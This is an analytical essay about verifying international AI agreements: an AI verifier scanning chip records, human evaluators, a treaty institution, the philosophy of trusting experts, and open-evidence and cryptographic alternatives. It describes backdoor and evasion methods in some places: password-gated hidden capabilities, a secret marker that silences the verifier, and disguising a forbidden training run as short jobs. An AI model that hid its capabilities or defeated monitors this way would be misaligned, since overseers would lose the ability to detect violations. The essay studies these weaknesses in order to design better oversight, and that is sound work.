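# When It Is Reasonable to Trust the Institutions at the End of an AI Verification Chain

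## Why verification ends in trusting someone

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "verification" to mean any process by which the parties to an international agreement assess one another's compliance. The paper credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. States may want similar agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), and some AI companies already let outsiders check their safety claims. In all these cases, a few people examine something that almost nobody else can and report what they found, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe them.

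Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The chips in each state's data centres keep records of what they run. Monitoring software searches these records for a forbidden training run, perhaps one that an engineer has cut into pieces and labelled as ordinary customer traffic. There are far too many records for people to read, so the core of the software is an AI model, the AI verifier. A team of evaluators tests the AI verifier and certifies that it works. A small institution created by the treaty appoints the evaluators and sends both governments a yearly report. The public hears one line of the report on the news, saying that no violations were found.

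A sequence like this, from a physical fact about some chips to the public's belief about it, is a *verification chain*. Each link gives a reason to trust the one before it. The records are useful only if the software reads them correctly, and a year without alerts from the software indicates compliance only if the evaluators were right about the software. Their certificate is credible if the institution chose competent people and didn't interfere with their work.

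### Why the AI verifier cannot certify itself

A verification chain continues past the software, even when software does the checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists three possible checkers: hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors. Hard-coded tests do only what their programmers specified in advance, whereas an AI auditor can invent new tests as it goes. Its operators can also wipe its memory afterwards, which nobody can do to a human inspector who has seen a rival's secrets.

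Someone has to vouch for the scope of a hard-coded test, even though it looks like the safest place to end verification because it has no judgement to corrupt. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers the purest version, a small hand-written program that anyone can rerun without the audited party's help. Even this program inherits faults from the data it reads. If the connection to the chip records cuts off after the first million entries, the program will check those entries and pass them. Its author may also have misunderstood the rule in the same way as the people who configured the system under audit. The program also produces no output on anything its author didn't think to check.

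An AI verifier has a wider scope but a worse version of the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that both write and test software, argues that checking means comparing a thing with a standard independent of it. When one process writes both the code and the tests, the tests carry over its assumptions and confirm them. Researchers have found that language models recognise their own text and score it more favourably than human judges do, and that the bias grows with the ability to recognise it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that self-checking misses the errors a model makes consistently. If the AI verifier has learned to read a certain pattern of short jobs as customer traffic, it may give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Better models would not remove the paper's other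 objection, that even a flawless self-check leaves no person who understands the result and accepts responsibility for it.

A second AI could check the first, and a third the second. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this only moves the gap in verification. The argument builds on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which says that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem also applies to a supervisor as general as the system below it, so any finite tower of supervisors has an uncertified top. This is less damaging for a treaty than it sounds, because Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs but leaves room for proofs about one deliberately simple program. The paper replies that a supervisor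 simple enough to certify may be too simple to notice the violation, which is plausible for a well-disguised training run. Even without the theorem, any finite tower of supervisors has a top one that no other supervisor checks.

So people have to evaluate the AI verifier, which may perceive more than they do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats every evaluator as an observer who can tell some things apart and not others. If two sets of chip records look identical to the evaluators, but the AI verifier passes one and flags the other, the evaluators learn that it distinguishes between them but not whether the distinction is the right one.

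Planted violations solve part of this problem. The evaluators hide forbidden runs in the records and count how many the AI verifier finds. They know the right answers because they planted the runs, but the score covers only the disguises they thought of. Harack and colleagues describe how a state could train a model whose dangerous abilities appear only after a password, so that no test without the password would detect them. They conclude that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The same trick would work on the AI verifier. A marker in the records, known only to the cheating state, could stop it from reporting violations.

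The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the evaluators' skill and on their candour about how hard they tried. The institution vouches for both because it appointed the evaluators. It is the *final verifier*, the person or body at the end of a verification chain, whose own conduct nobody else in the chain checks. *Residual trust* is the dependence on its honesty and competence that remains for the governments and the public after all the available checking is over.

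One could add an inspector of the institution, and then an inspector of the inspector. This regress was the subject of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Hurwicz traced the question to the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that guarding wives was useless because husbands could not trust the guards either. Some five centuries before Juvenal, Plato had thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight at all. The same regress arises in AI verification. Harack and colleagues imagine one state running secret tests on another's AI model. The tests could also serve as espionage, because a question about whether the model recognises a certain camouflage pattern might expose a weakness in the other side's defences. So somebody must check the tests, and then somebody must check those checks. Harack and colleagues offer a few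 partial remedies but put a robust solution outside the scope of their report.

### Believing what only others can check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that believing a claim like the one on the news need not be mere credulity. If A has good reasons, meaning evidence, to believe a proposition, and B lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has it, then Hardwig held that B has good reasons to believe the proposition too. This is so even if B never made the inquiry, could never learn to make it, cannot judge A's evidence and would not understand it. In the example, A is an evaluator, B is a citizen, and the proposition is that the AI verifier catches hidden training runs.

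Hardwig supports this mainly by showing what follows from denying it. People in a complex society believe far more than any of them could check. If believing things at second hand were irrational, most of their beliefs would be irrational, and they would become less rational as their society found out more. Experts rely on second-hand belief too. Hardwig reproduced the first page of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then sifted some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. He noted that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. If anyone knows the paper's result, they know it partly by believing colleagues.

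Two of Hardwig's qualifications are important for a treaty. The first is that when B relies on A, B's reasons for trusting A add nothing to the evidence for the proposition itself. "The chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere," Hardwig wrote, and for the chain to be sound it must end with someone who has the evidence. If ten officials repeat one evaluator's finding, they add no evidence to what the evaluator saw. The second is that B can ask C about A, as a patient asks a family doctor about a heart specialist, but then B relies on C. Hardwig thought this refines the dependence without removing it.

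Hardwig also allowed that a layman can sometimes rationally refuse to defer to an expert. The layman may suspect that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues, or is giving way to pressure from others in the field. Such suspicions count for more from a layman than from a fellow expert, because a fellow expert can test the argument and catch the fraud, while a layman can only accept or reject what the expert says. Hardwig treated these cases as exceptions to a general duty to defer. In an agreement between rivals they are closer to the normal case, so facts about who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them become a large part of the evidence that outsiders have.

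In a second paper, in 1991, Hardwig described trust in experts as at least partly blind. According to Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he also argued there that institutional penalties for scientific fraud are often absent or ineffective, so fear of punishment cannot explain why scientists are honest. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to the word "blind". A juror who did not see the crime can still ask whether the witness was there and has good eyesight, and a novice can similarly gather evidence about an expert. Goldman proposed five sources of evidence: how well the expert answers critics, whether other experts agree, what those who appraise experts think, the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

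Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these five criteria but denies that the criteria can tell them whom to trust unless they already trust some sources. A practised debater will seem more convincing than an honest scientist. Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views independently enough, and judging that takes expertise. Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend their trust from existing sources to new ones, so the criteria help only those whose existing trust is well placed. This seems right about the treaty institution. Track record ought to be the best of the five criteria, but it is especially weak there. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were wrong, while an institution that missed a secret training run may never find out, so ten years of clean reports could come from either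 a good inspector or a useless one.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, though everyday speech confuses them. A government can trust a corrupt institution or distrust an honest one. Trustworthiness means being honest, competent and reliable in a particular task, so the evaluators may deserve trust to test software but not to keep a military secret.

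To rely on something is to plan on what it will do. People rely on shelves and on the weather, and when a shelf gives way the owner is disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Trust is reliance with something added, and philosophers disagree about what. Annette Baier says it is an expectation of goodwill, and Russell Hardin says it is an expectation that the other party has its own interest in looking after yours. Katherine Hawley thinks it is a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and whose leftovers you eat. You only rely on the colleague until the two of you make plans to eat together, after which you could fairly feel let down if they didn't follow through. Goodwill is a lot to expect between rival states. Hawley's version fits a treaty better, since an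 inspector's mandate is a written commitment, and Hardin's fits an institution that wants its mandate renewed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past some threshold, the more you monitor someone, the less you are trusting them. A verification chain replaces trust with monitoring at each link until there is no further way to monitor.

In *Science Without Trust*, a recent reply to Hardwig, Machery (2025) argues that scientists can work together by relying on one another's reports without trusting them. Trusting a report means assuming that the speaker has succeeded in speaking from good reasons. Relying on it, in Machery's sense, is less demanding, because it means assuming only that the speaker is able to do so and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters knowing that they will miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker follows a stranger's uncertain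 directions, then asks the next person they meet. Governments could likewise treat the final institution's report as an honest attempt that may be mistaken. But they would still have to assume that the institution is trying, which people often doubt about a final verifier. Governments also have no further verifier to consult, whereas the hiker can ask someone else.

### Three ways to end a chain

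A verification chain can end in a body that no one checks, in a circle of bodies that check one another, or in evidence that anyone can inspect. The partial remedies that Harack and colleagues suggest for the regress they describe correspond to these three endings: neutral third parties, many actors who build their own tests and compare results, and public code for testing the private tests.

Plato's answer is a body that nobody checks. Everyone then knows whom to blame if something goes wrong, and a neutral body may get more access to a data centre than a rival could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state under inspection may more readily believe in the good faith of a third party than in that of an adversary, who might steal information or tamper with equipment. But the whole arrangement then depends on one group of people, who become an obvious target for anyone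 who wants to cheat by corrupting the inspectors.

If the checks run in a circle, the institution might audit the evaluators, the two governments might audit the institution, and the evaluators might publish complaints about either government. Each member is checked by another, but no one checks the circle as a whole, and it can fail all at once if its members share a funder, a method or a blind spot.

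Much of the technical work on AI agreements, such as tamper-evident chips and cryptographic proofs of what a computer ran, aims to replace the final verifier with evidence that anyone may inspect. Two things limit this approach. First, states will not publish everything, and a published test gives a cheat something to rehearse against, though Harack and colleagues point out that rehearsing costs money. Second, few people can understand the evidence, so the rest, like Hardwig's layman, will still rely on those few. They are better placed than before, because nobody has to appoint the people who check the evidence, and a checker who finds a fault can show it to others.

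### What better tests can and cannot do

A small calculation shows how much the final verifier matters compared with the quality of the tests. It treats the evaluators and the institution as a single auditor. Before any audit, there is a 10% chance that a state is violating the agreement. There is also a 20% chance that the auditor is captured, meaning that it serves the party it checks and not those who rely on it. An honest auditor catches 90% of violations, a captured one reports none, and neither raises false alarms. Suppose the auditor reports no violation.

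Out of 1,000 such audits, suppose the state is complying in 900, and all of those reports are clean. In the other 100 the state is cheating. Captured auditors handle 20 of these and pass them all, while honest auditors handle 80, catch 72 and miss 8. Of the 928 clean reports, 28 are false, so a clean report leaves about a 3.0% chance of a violation. The audit is well worth having, because that chance was 10% beforehand. If the honest auditors had a perfect test, they would catch the 8 cases they missed, but the captured auditors would still pass their 20. That would leave 20 false reports among 920, or about 2.2%.

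In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a violation, *d* the share of violations that an honest auditor catches and *c* the chance of capture, the chance of a violation after a clean report is

$$\frac{p\,[c+(1-c)(1-d)]}{p\,[c+(1-c)(1-d)]+(1-p)}$$

With a perfect test (*d* = 1), this falls to *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*), which is zero only if *c* is zero, however good the chips and software become.

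| Violations an honest auditor catches | Chance of capture | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 1.1% |

Halving the chance of capture does slightly more good here than perfecting the test. Repetition does not help much either. If the same auditor returns year after year to the same state, the figure sinks towards 2.2% and stays there, because a captured auditor passes the state every time. (A second auditor can push it lower, to the extent that the two do not fail together.)

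The assumptions favor the auditor by treating capture as equally likely whether or not the state is cheating, even though a state that intends to cheat has the most to gain from capturing its auditor. If the chance of capture is 50% among cheating states, a clean report leaves a 5.8% chance of a violation. The 20% chance of capture was also assumed. No test of a chip could establish it, and a clean report raises it slightly, to about 21.6%. People have to estimate it from what they know about the auditor and its circumstances.

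Five conditions recur in proposals for lowering that number, or for limiting the harm when the estimate is wrong. *Transparency* means that the final verifier publishes its evidence and methods so that outsiders can repeat the check. *Independent audit* means examination by a body that the examined party does not choose, pay, direct or reward. *Adversarial plurality* means that several verifiers have opposed interests and can expose each other's errors or lies. *Exit* means that those relying on a verifier can switch to another or leave the agreement without unbearable loss. *Liability* means that a verifier must pay or be punished for harm caused by its false or careless verification.

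## The case for intelligent accountability

None of these conditions removes the need for some trust, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks nothing could. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill (2002) argued that every elaborate measure for keeping people honest rests in the end on trusting somebody. People don't need trust where they have proof, but they need it elsewhere because guarantees are always incomplete. The practical problem is how to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't.

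### Placing trust well

People can trust or distrust without good evidence, so more trust is not always the cure that much public discussion takes it to be. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, which he stole, and more trust would have increased the losses. Some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles, and more distrust would have made this worse. Polls record such attitudes whether or not the evidence supports them. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% trusted journalists to. O'Neill discussed the poll in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London in March 2009, and thought such figures didn't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor.

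In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill made the same complaint about academic research. Polls of attitudes help political parties and advertisers influence people, but someone deciding whom to trust needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the task at hand. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill allows a narrow exception for consumer rankings, which can guide trust if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. Inspections of secret data centres are far from standardised products, so this exception does not cover them.

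People's actions are often better evidence of trust than their answers to pollsters. Those who really mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and most people do neither. But O'Neill concedes that where people have no choice, their conduct shows neither trust nor mistrust. Citizens can't opt out of an arms agreement, so public calm about a treaty institution doesn't show that the public trusts it, let alone that trusting it would be reasonable.

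Honesty, competence and reliability don't always occur together. An evaluator may report candidly on a badly designed test, design a good test but slant the result, or design and report tests well one year and carelessly the next. O'Neill adds that evidence of trustworthiness is always harder to get than evidence of trust, because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

Audit is one way to get such evidence indirectly. It gives those under audit a reason to behave well, since exposure would harm them, and it gives outsiders grounds for believing or disbelieving them. A system can give people a reason to behave well without helping outsiders judge them. O'Neill's example is the consent form a patient signs before an operation. The form protects the doctor from liability, and the doctor is probably trustworthy, but a patient who can't understand the form learns nothing from it about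 the doctor.

### What targets do to the work they measure

O'Neill's Reith lecture "Called to Account" criticized a kind of accountability that had spread through British public services over the previous two decades. The government set targets, ranked schools and hospitals in league tables, and tied funding to the rankings. O'Neill borrowed the phrase "audit explosion" from Michael Power, whose criticism of auditing is more sweeping than hers.

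In O'Neill's account, targets do harm because officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, knowing that these are at best stand-ins for what they care about. Once funding depends on an indicator, people work to improve that indicator. A school has reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list fastest by favouring certain procedures, whatever the medical priorities. The public then blames teachers and doctors for responding to incentives that government created. O'Neill thought that in practice institutions answered to regulators, departments and funders, although league tables were supposed to make them answer to the public.

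The same thing could easily happen to the AI verifier. Suppose the treaty requires it to catch 90% of the forbidden runs that the evaluators plant. They plant 200, with 25 in each of eight disguises, and the AI verifier passes by catching 184, or 92%. But all 16 misses are in one disguise, runs cut into jobs of less than an hour, where it caught only 9 of 25. A state that wanted to cheat would choose that disguise, and its chance of being caught would be about 36%. If the evaluators' next contract depends on the pass rate, they have a reason to plant fewer runs in that disguise next year, which they can do without lying.

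O'Neill's evidence that the reforms failed overall is weaker than her account of the mechanism. Her main evidence was that reported trust fell during the decades in which accountability grew. In 2009 she called this one of the most startling facts in the literature, which is awkward given her view that polls reveal very little about trust. In the Reith Lectures she said she was judging the reforms by their own standards. That is fair in a debate, but it doesn't show that targets lowered trust. Her examples of exam boards and waiting lists are more persuasive because they show how the incentive works.

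### Informed and independent judges

O'Neill offered intelligent accountability as an alternative, which she presented as a sketch of some possibilities. An institution should have some freedom to govern itself in a way that suits its task, within a framework of financial and other reporting. Its reports should be neither wholly standardised nor relentlessly detailed, because much of what it must account for is hard to measure. It should describe its successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, and those people should judge the work itself and report what they find. People reviewing the treaty's evaluators would have to ask whether the evaluators looked in the right places, which cannot be determined from a form.

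Self-government should worry anyone relying on a final verifier. O'Neill doesn't think it is enough by itself. In 2012 she gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry into the conduct of the British press. The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, an account of her public influence, records that the inquiry took up her warning that codes of ethics are not enough where a profession lacks the power or the will to discipline its own members.

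She is also less enthusiastic about transparency than many reformers. She thinks deception destroys trust but secrecy is often harmless. Patients, for example, have long confided in doctors on the understanding that the doctors would tell nobody else. People who know the public will read everything they write may be less truthful, as head teachers are when they write bland references, a worry the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has since developed. A large amount of unsorted information may also leave readers more confused than before.

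O'Neill wants people to be able to trace a claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. Socrates refused to write his philosophy down because a text can reach readers without its author there to answer questions. Checking takes some effort, and reading a second copy of the same newspaper isn't a check on the first.

### Disclosure and communication

O'Neill sat on the working group for the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which cites her for the view that merely disclosing data has very little value. The report sets four tests for communicating data:

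- *Accessible*: people can readily find the data.
- *Intelligible*: those who want to scrutinise the data can understand the account that comes with it. What a specialist finds clear may baffle a specialist in the next field, so different audiences need different accounts.
- *Assessable*: readers can judge what they are told. They can see whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, whether its source is competent, who paid for the work, and what interests might have swayed it.
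- *Usable*: others can reuse the data, which takes background information on how its makers collected, selected and treated it.

An institution that put every chip record from a data centre on a public server would pass the first test but probably fail the others. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a Royal Society post welcoming a government plan for open research data, notes that large-scale disclosure usually can't meet the criteria. It puts the cost of preparing data properly at 1 to 10% of research funding.

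Specialists can do a great deal with data that meets the tests. In May 2011 an unusual strain of E. coli broke out in Hamburg, infecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists in Shenzhen, working with colleagues in Hamburg, released a draft of its genome under an open licence. Within a day others had assembled it, and within a week they had filed two dozen analyses. Most people could not have used the same files. According to a footnote in the Royal Society's report, probably only an expert can judge whether a source is competent, and everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review.

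### How an outsider can judge an expert

Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence for people in this position, and they vary considerably in strength. One is the arguments that experts give. Few citizens could follow a dispute about chip records well enough to be convinced by the argument itself, but they might notice that one side answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman thinks this is some indication of who knows more, though a smooth delivery is not.

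Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Let *H* be the claim that the AI verifier works, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that two evaluators endorse it. By Bayes' theorem, learning that both endorse it multiplies the odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly the first endorsement supports *H*, and the right-hand fraction measures how much support the second adds. If the second evaluator is equally likely to follow the first whether *H* is true or false, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. In Goldman's example, the number of slavish followers a guru has is no evidence that the guru is right.

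Suppose, using invented figures, that the first evaluator endorses a working AI verifier 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. After an endorsement, someone who began at even odds should be 75% confident that the verifier works. A second endorsement, from an evaluator who ran separate tests with the same accuracy, would raise that to 90%. If the second evaluator instead only reads the first one's report, and agrees with 95% of correct endorsements and 60% of mistaken ones, a second endorsement would raise confidence to only about 83%.

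An expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider can ask who paid for a study without understanding oncology. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to spot, because every expert they might consult has it.

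Track records help when outsiders can eventually check them. Goldman points out that only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. The treaty institution has no such record on hidden training runs, but it could partly build one if the two governments' own experts planted some. The evaluators could publish a forecast of how many planted runs the AI verifier would miss, and anyone could later compare it with the actual number missed. The comparison would cover only the disguises that the governments were willing to reveal.

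Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about ordinary citizens. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that policy can rest on science that voters can't assess and still be democratically legitimate, as long as they can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree. Her criteria concern the experts' qualifications, their honesty, and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which includes submitting work to peer review and answering critics instead of repeating a refuted claim. She tried the criteria on global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web could easily apply them. Yet surveys showed a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so people who could make the judgement often didn't make it, or made it badly. Climate science is also a favourable case because many researchers argue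 about it in public, whereas one team of evaluators working on secret records produces no consensus for a citizen to look up.

### When accountability improves judgement

O'Neill's proposal assumes that evaluators do better work when they expect informed questioning. At Gresham College, she said that research on whether systems of accountability produce trustworthy performance would be far more useful than more surveys of trust. Psychologists had by then been running relevant experiments for more than two decades, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed them in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*.

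In these experiments, people typically make a judgement, and the experimenter varies what they expect to happen afterwards. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people saw the evidence from a criminal case, in an order that varied between them, and then assessed the defendant's guilt. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they saw first, as did those who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify it. Those who knew beforehand did not show this bias.

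In another experiment that year, Tetlock asked people for their opinions on controversial issues. Those who knew they would be explaining themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards that person's views. Those who didn't know the listener's views thought about the issues in a more complex way. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that people who had already committed themselves to an opinion tended to respond to accountability by bolstering that opinion.

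Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability best encourages self-critical thinking when people know about it before they form a view and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgement than about which answer they gave. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

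O'Neill argued on philosophical grounds for informed and independent judges, and the experiments support her but add conditions about timing and what the evaluators know. The treaty's evaluators can guess what each government hopes to hear. They may lean towards a clean report if they expect questions from the inspected state's officials, and towards an unfavourable one if they expect questions from the rival's. It would be better to tell the evaluators at the outset that a panel will question them, but choose its members by lot only after the evaluation is finished. A team that certified the AI verifier last year also has a past decision to defend, which is a reason to give the renewal to a different team.

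Process accountability means answering for how a decision was made, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should assess employees, reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of process accountability, and notes some blind spots in that research. Inspections under a treaty have to be judged mostly on process, because their outcome may never be known. But process accountability can turn into the box-ticking that O'Neill attacked. To guard against this, the panel should ask the evaluators why they chose their tests, as well as checking that they followed the approved steps.

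It is uncertain how far these findings apply to professional inspectors, because a short laboratory exercise has little in common with months of work on which someone's career depends. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, a job similar to the evaluators', called accountability "no panacea" and recommended carefully controlled field trials of any remedy. The experiments also studied careless or biased thinking by people with no particular reason to lie, so they provide little evidence about an evaluator who has taken a bribe.

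### What a report on the AI verifier should contain

Suppose the evaluators now have to write up their 200 planted runs. If they report only that the AI verifier met its 90% target, their report will be true but will mislead almost everyone. A better report would open with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. It would give the version of the AI verifier, the data centres whose records it checked, the dates covered, and the results by disguise: it caught all 175 runs in seven of the disguises and 9 of the 25 in the eighth.

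The evaluators' report would also cover what they did not do. For example, they may not have tested whether a secret marker in the records could stop the AI verifier from reporting what it finds, or the host may have refused them some of the records. Readers also need to know how many people worked on the tests, for how long, and what they would have tried with another month. Without these details, readers can't tell a thorough search that found little from a lazy one.

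According to the University of Cambridge, the Leveson report endorsed six principles of openness that O'Neill had proposed for journalists. They cover payments received, payments made, financial and other interests, errors, sources, and comments from the public, with an exception for sources whose secrecy serves the public interest. Most of these principles also suit evaluators. Evaluators should disclose in their reports who pays them and who can dismiss them, who read the draft and what changed as a result, and which of their earlier findings proved mistaken.

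Other specialists need enough detail to repeat the tests, and citizens need a summary of about a page in plain words. That summary has to include the bad result. O'Neill warned against offering "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", and a summary that gave the 92% but left out the 36% would be an example of this.

Some of the detail should stay secret, at least for a while. If the evaluators described the eighth disguise before engineers had fixed the AI verifier, they would be telling cheats how to defeat it. O'Neill distinguishes secrecy from deception, and withholding this detail need not deceive anyone. The public version can state that one of the eight disguises usually defeats the AI verifier, without saying which, and the panel can see the full results. The evaluators should also sign the report and answer the panel's questions in person, because a written report can't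 answer questions, which is the fault Socrates found in all writing.

### Who judges the judges?

The panel members are experts too, so a citizen who can't tell whether the evaluators tested the AI verifier properly can't tell whether the panel questioned the evaluators properly either. Intelligent accountability therefore seems to add a link to the verification chain and move the residual trust from the evaluators to the panel. Levy's argument also applies here, because people will pick out good judges only if they already trust some good sources.

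O'Neill accepts that the regress has no end. Her best reply is that no arrangement can supply the guarantee the critic is asking for, and that people need better evidence than they had. She said at Gresham that indirect ways of judging are fallible but not stupid. A shopper who knows little about computers can look at the specification, the brand and the warranty, and buy with some confidence. Similarly, citizens can find out who chose the panel, whether its members ever dissent, whether its questions have led the evaluators to correct anything, and whether experts from both governments accept its conclusions.

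The calculation about captured auditors gives a rough idea of how much a fallible panel could add. With a 20% chance of capture, a clean report left about a 3.0% chance of a violation. Suppose the panel exposes half of the captured auditors, and everyone ignores the reports of those exposed. Of the original 1,000 audits, 828 clean reports remain, 18 of them false. The chance of a violation falls to about 2.2%, the same improvement that a perfect test would have brought. But if the panel serves the inspected state in exactly the cases where the auditor does, it exposes nobody and the chance stays at about 3.0%, though the public may still feel safer.

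So the reply works only as far as outsiders can learn about the panel from some source other than the institution the panel is judging. O'Neill says that people often withhold trust from sources they have no way to investigate, and that this is reasonable. If the treaty institution chose both the evaluators and the panel, held the questioning in private and published only the verdict, citizens would have no good reason to believe its clean reports, even if every one of them were true.

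## The case for open evidence and proof in place of trust

If the treaty institution published its evidence along with its verdict, citizens would depend less on whoever chose the panel. Some researchers would go much further, putting less effort into finding trustworthy people and more into reducing what anyone has to take on trust, either by publishing the evidence for a claim or by proving it outright. Published evidence lets other specialists redo the reasoning, and a mathematical proof is equally valid if the person offering it is dishonest.

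### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, applied the first of these ideas to AI companies. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that investigates how dangerous the companies' models are. She thinks the industry will probably need shared standards for keeping AI under human control. Nobody can write them yet, because people don't agree on how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it, or how well that works. The companies' public claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute cleanly, so they don't settle these disagreements. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to focus less on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can.

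Publishing detailed evidence would help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share details privately, so they read each other's published reports, which seldom include enough detail for a reader to reproduce a method and test it. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry examine the evidence. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from rapid AI development. It would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell how thorough the work was, and a company that wants a good verdict will look for a friendly evaluator.

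Cotra concedes that outside scientists must still generally trust that evaluators aren't lying outright, but says they shouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement about hard scientific questions. In O'Neill's terms, publication is a better check on competence than on honesty. Publication is also never complete. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Companies can also ask for redactions.

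In the earlier calculation, captured auditors wrote 20 of the 28 false reports among 928 clean ones. Suppose 15 of those 20 auditors interpreted real data too favorably and the other 5 made their data up. If outsiders who can see the data catch all 15, only 13 false reports remain among 913, or about 1.4%, a bigger improvement than a perfect test would bring. The 15-to-5 split is hypothetical, but fabrication clearly needs a different remedy, and cryptography offers one.

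### Showing a result without the data

The evidence in an arms agreement contains military and commercial secrets, so the inspected state will not publish it. *Privacy-preserving computation* is a family of techniques for running agreed code on private data and showing someone else the result, in a way that lets them confirm that the right code ran on the right data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a version for rival states. In the treaty example it would work roughly like this:

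1. As each job runs, special hardware computes a *cryptographic commitment* to the job's records. This is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the records but that no other records would match. The rival government receives the fingerprint, and the records stay where they are.
2. Later, the rival government picks some of the fingerprints. The inspected state brings the matching records to a data centre that both sides oversee.
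3. Computers there work out the fingerprints again. If the state has altered a record, its fingerprint no longer matches.
4. The testing code runs on the records and releases only its verdict.

Random selection makes this check fairly powerful. If a forbidden run makes up 1% of the jobs and the rival picks 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one piece of the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the test must also recognise the piece, and the run must have used chips that produce fingerprints.

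Simpler versions already exist. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a demonstration in which organisations inspected code together and then ran it on their private data. Such demonstrations depend on hardware features like confidential computing, in which a chip shields data from other software on the machine and provides evidence of which code it ran. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers never meant it to withstand a great power, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

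Fingerprints give no information about chips that a state has hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore splits the task into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking for undeclared ones. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence agencies. A full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. For now, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers, because engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment. States could set up the human layers sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many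 people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

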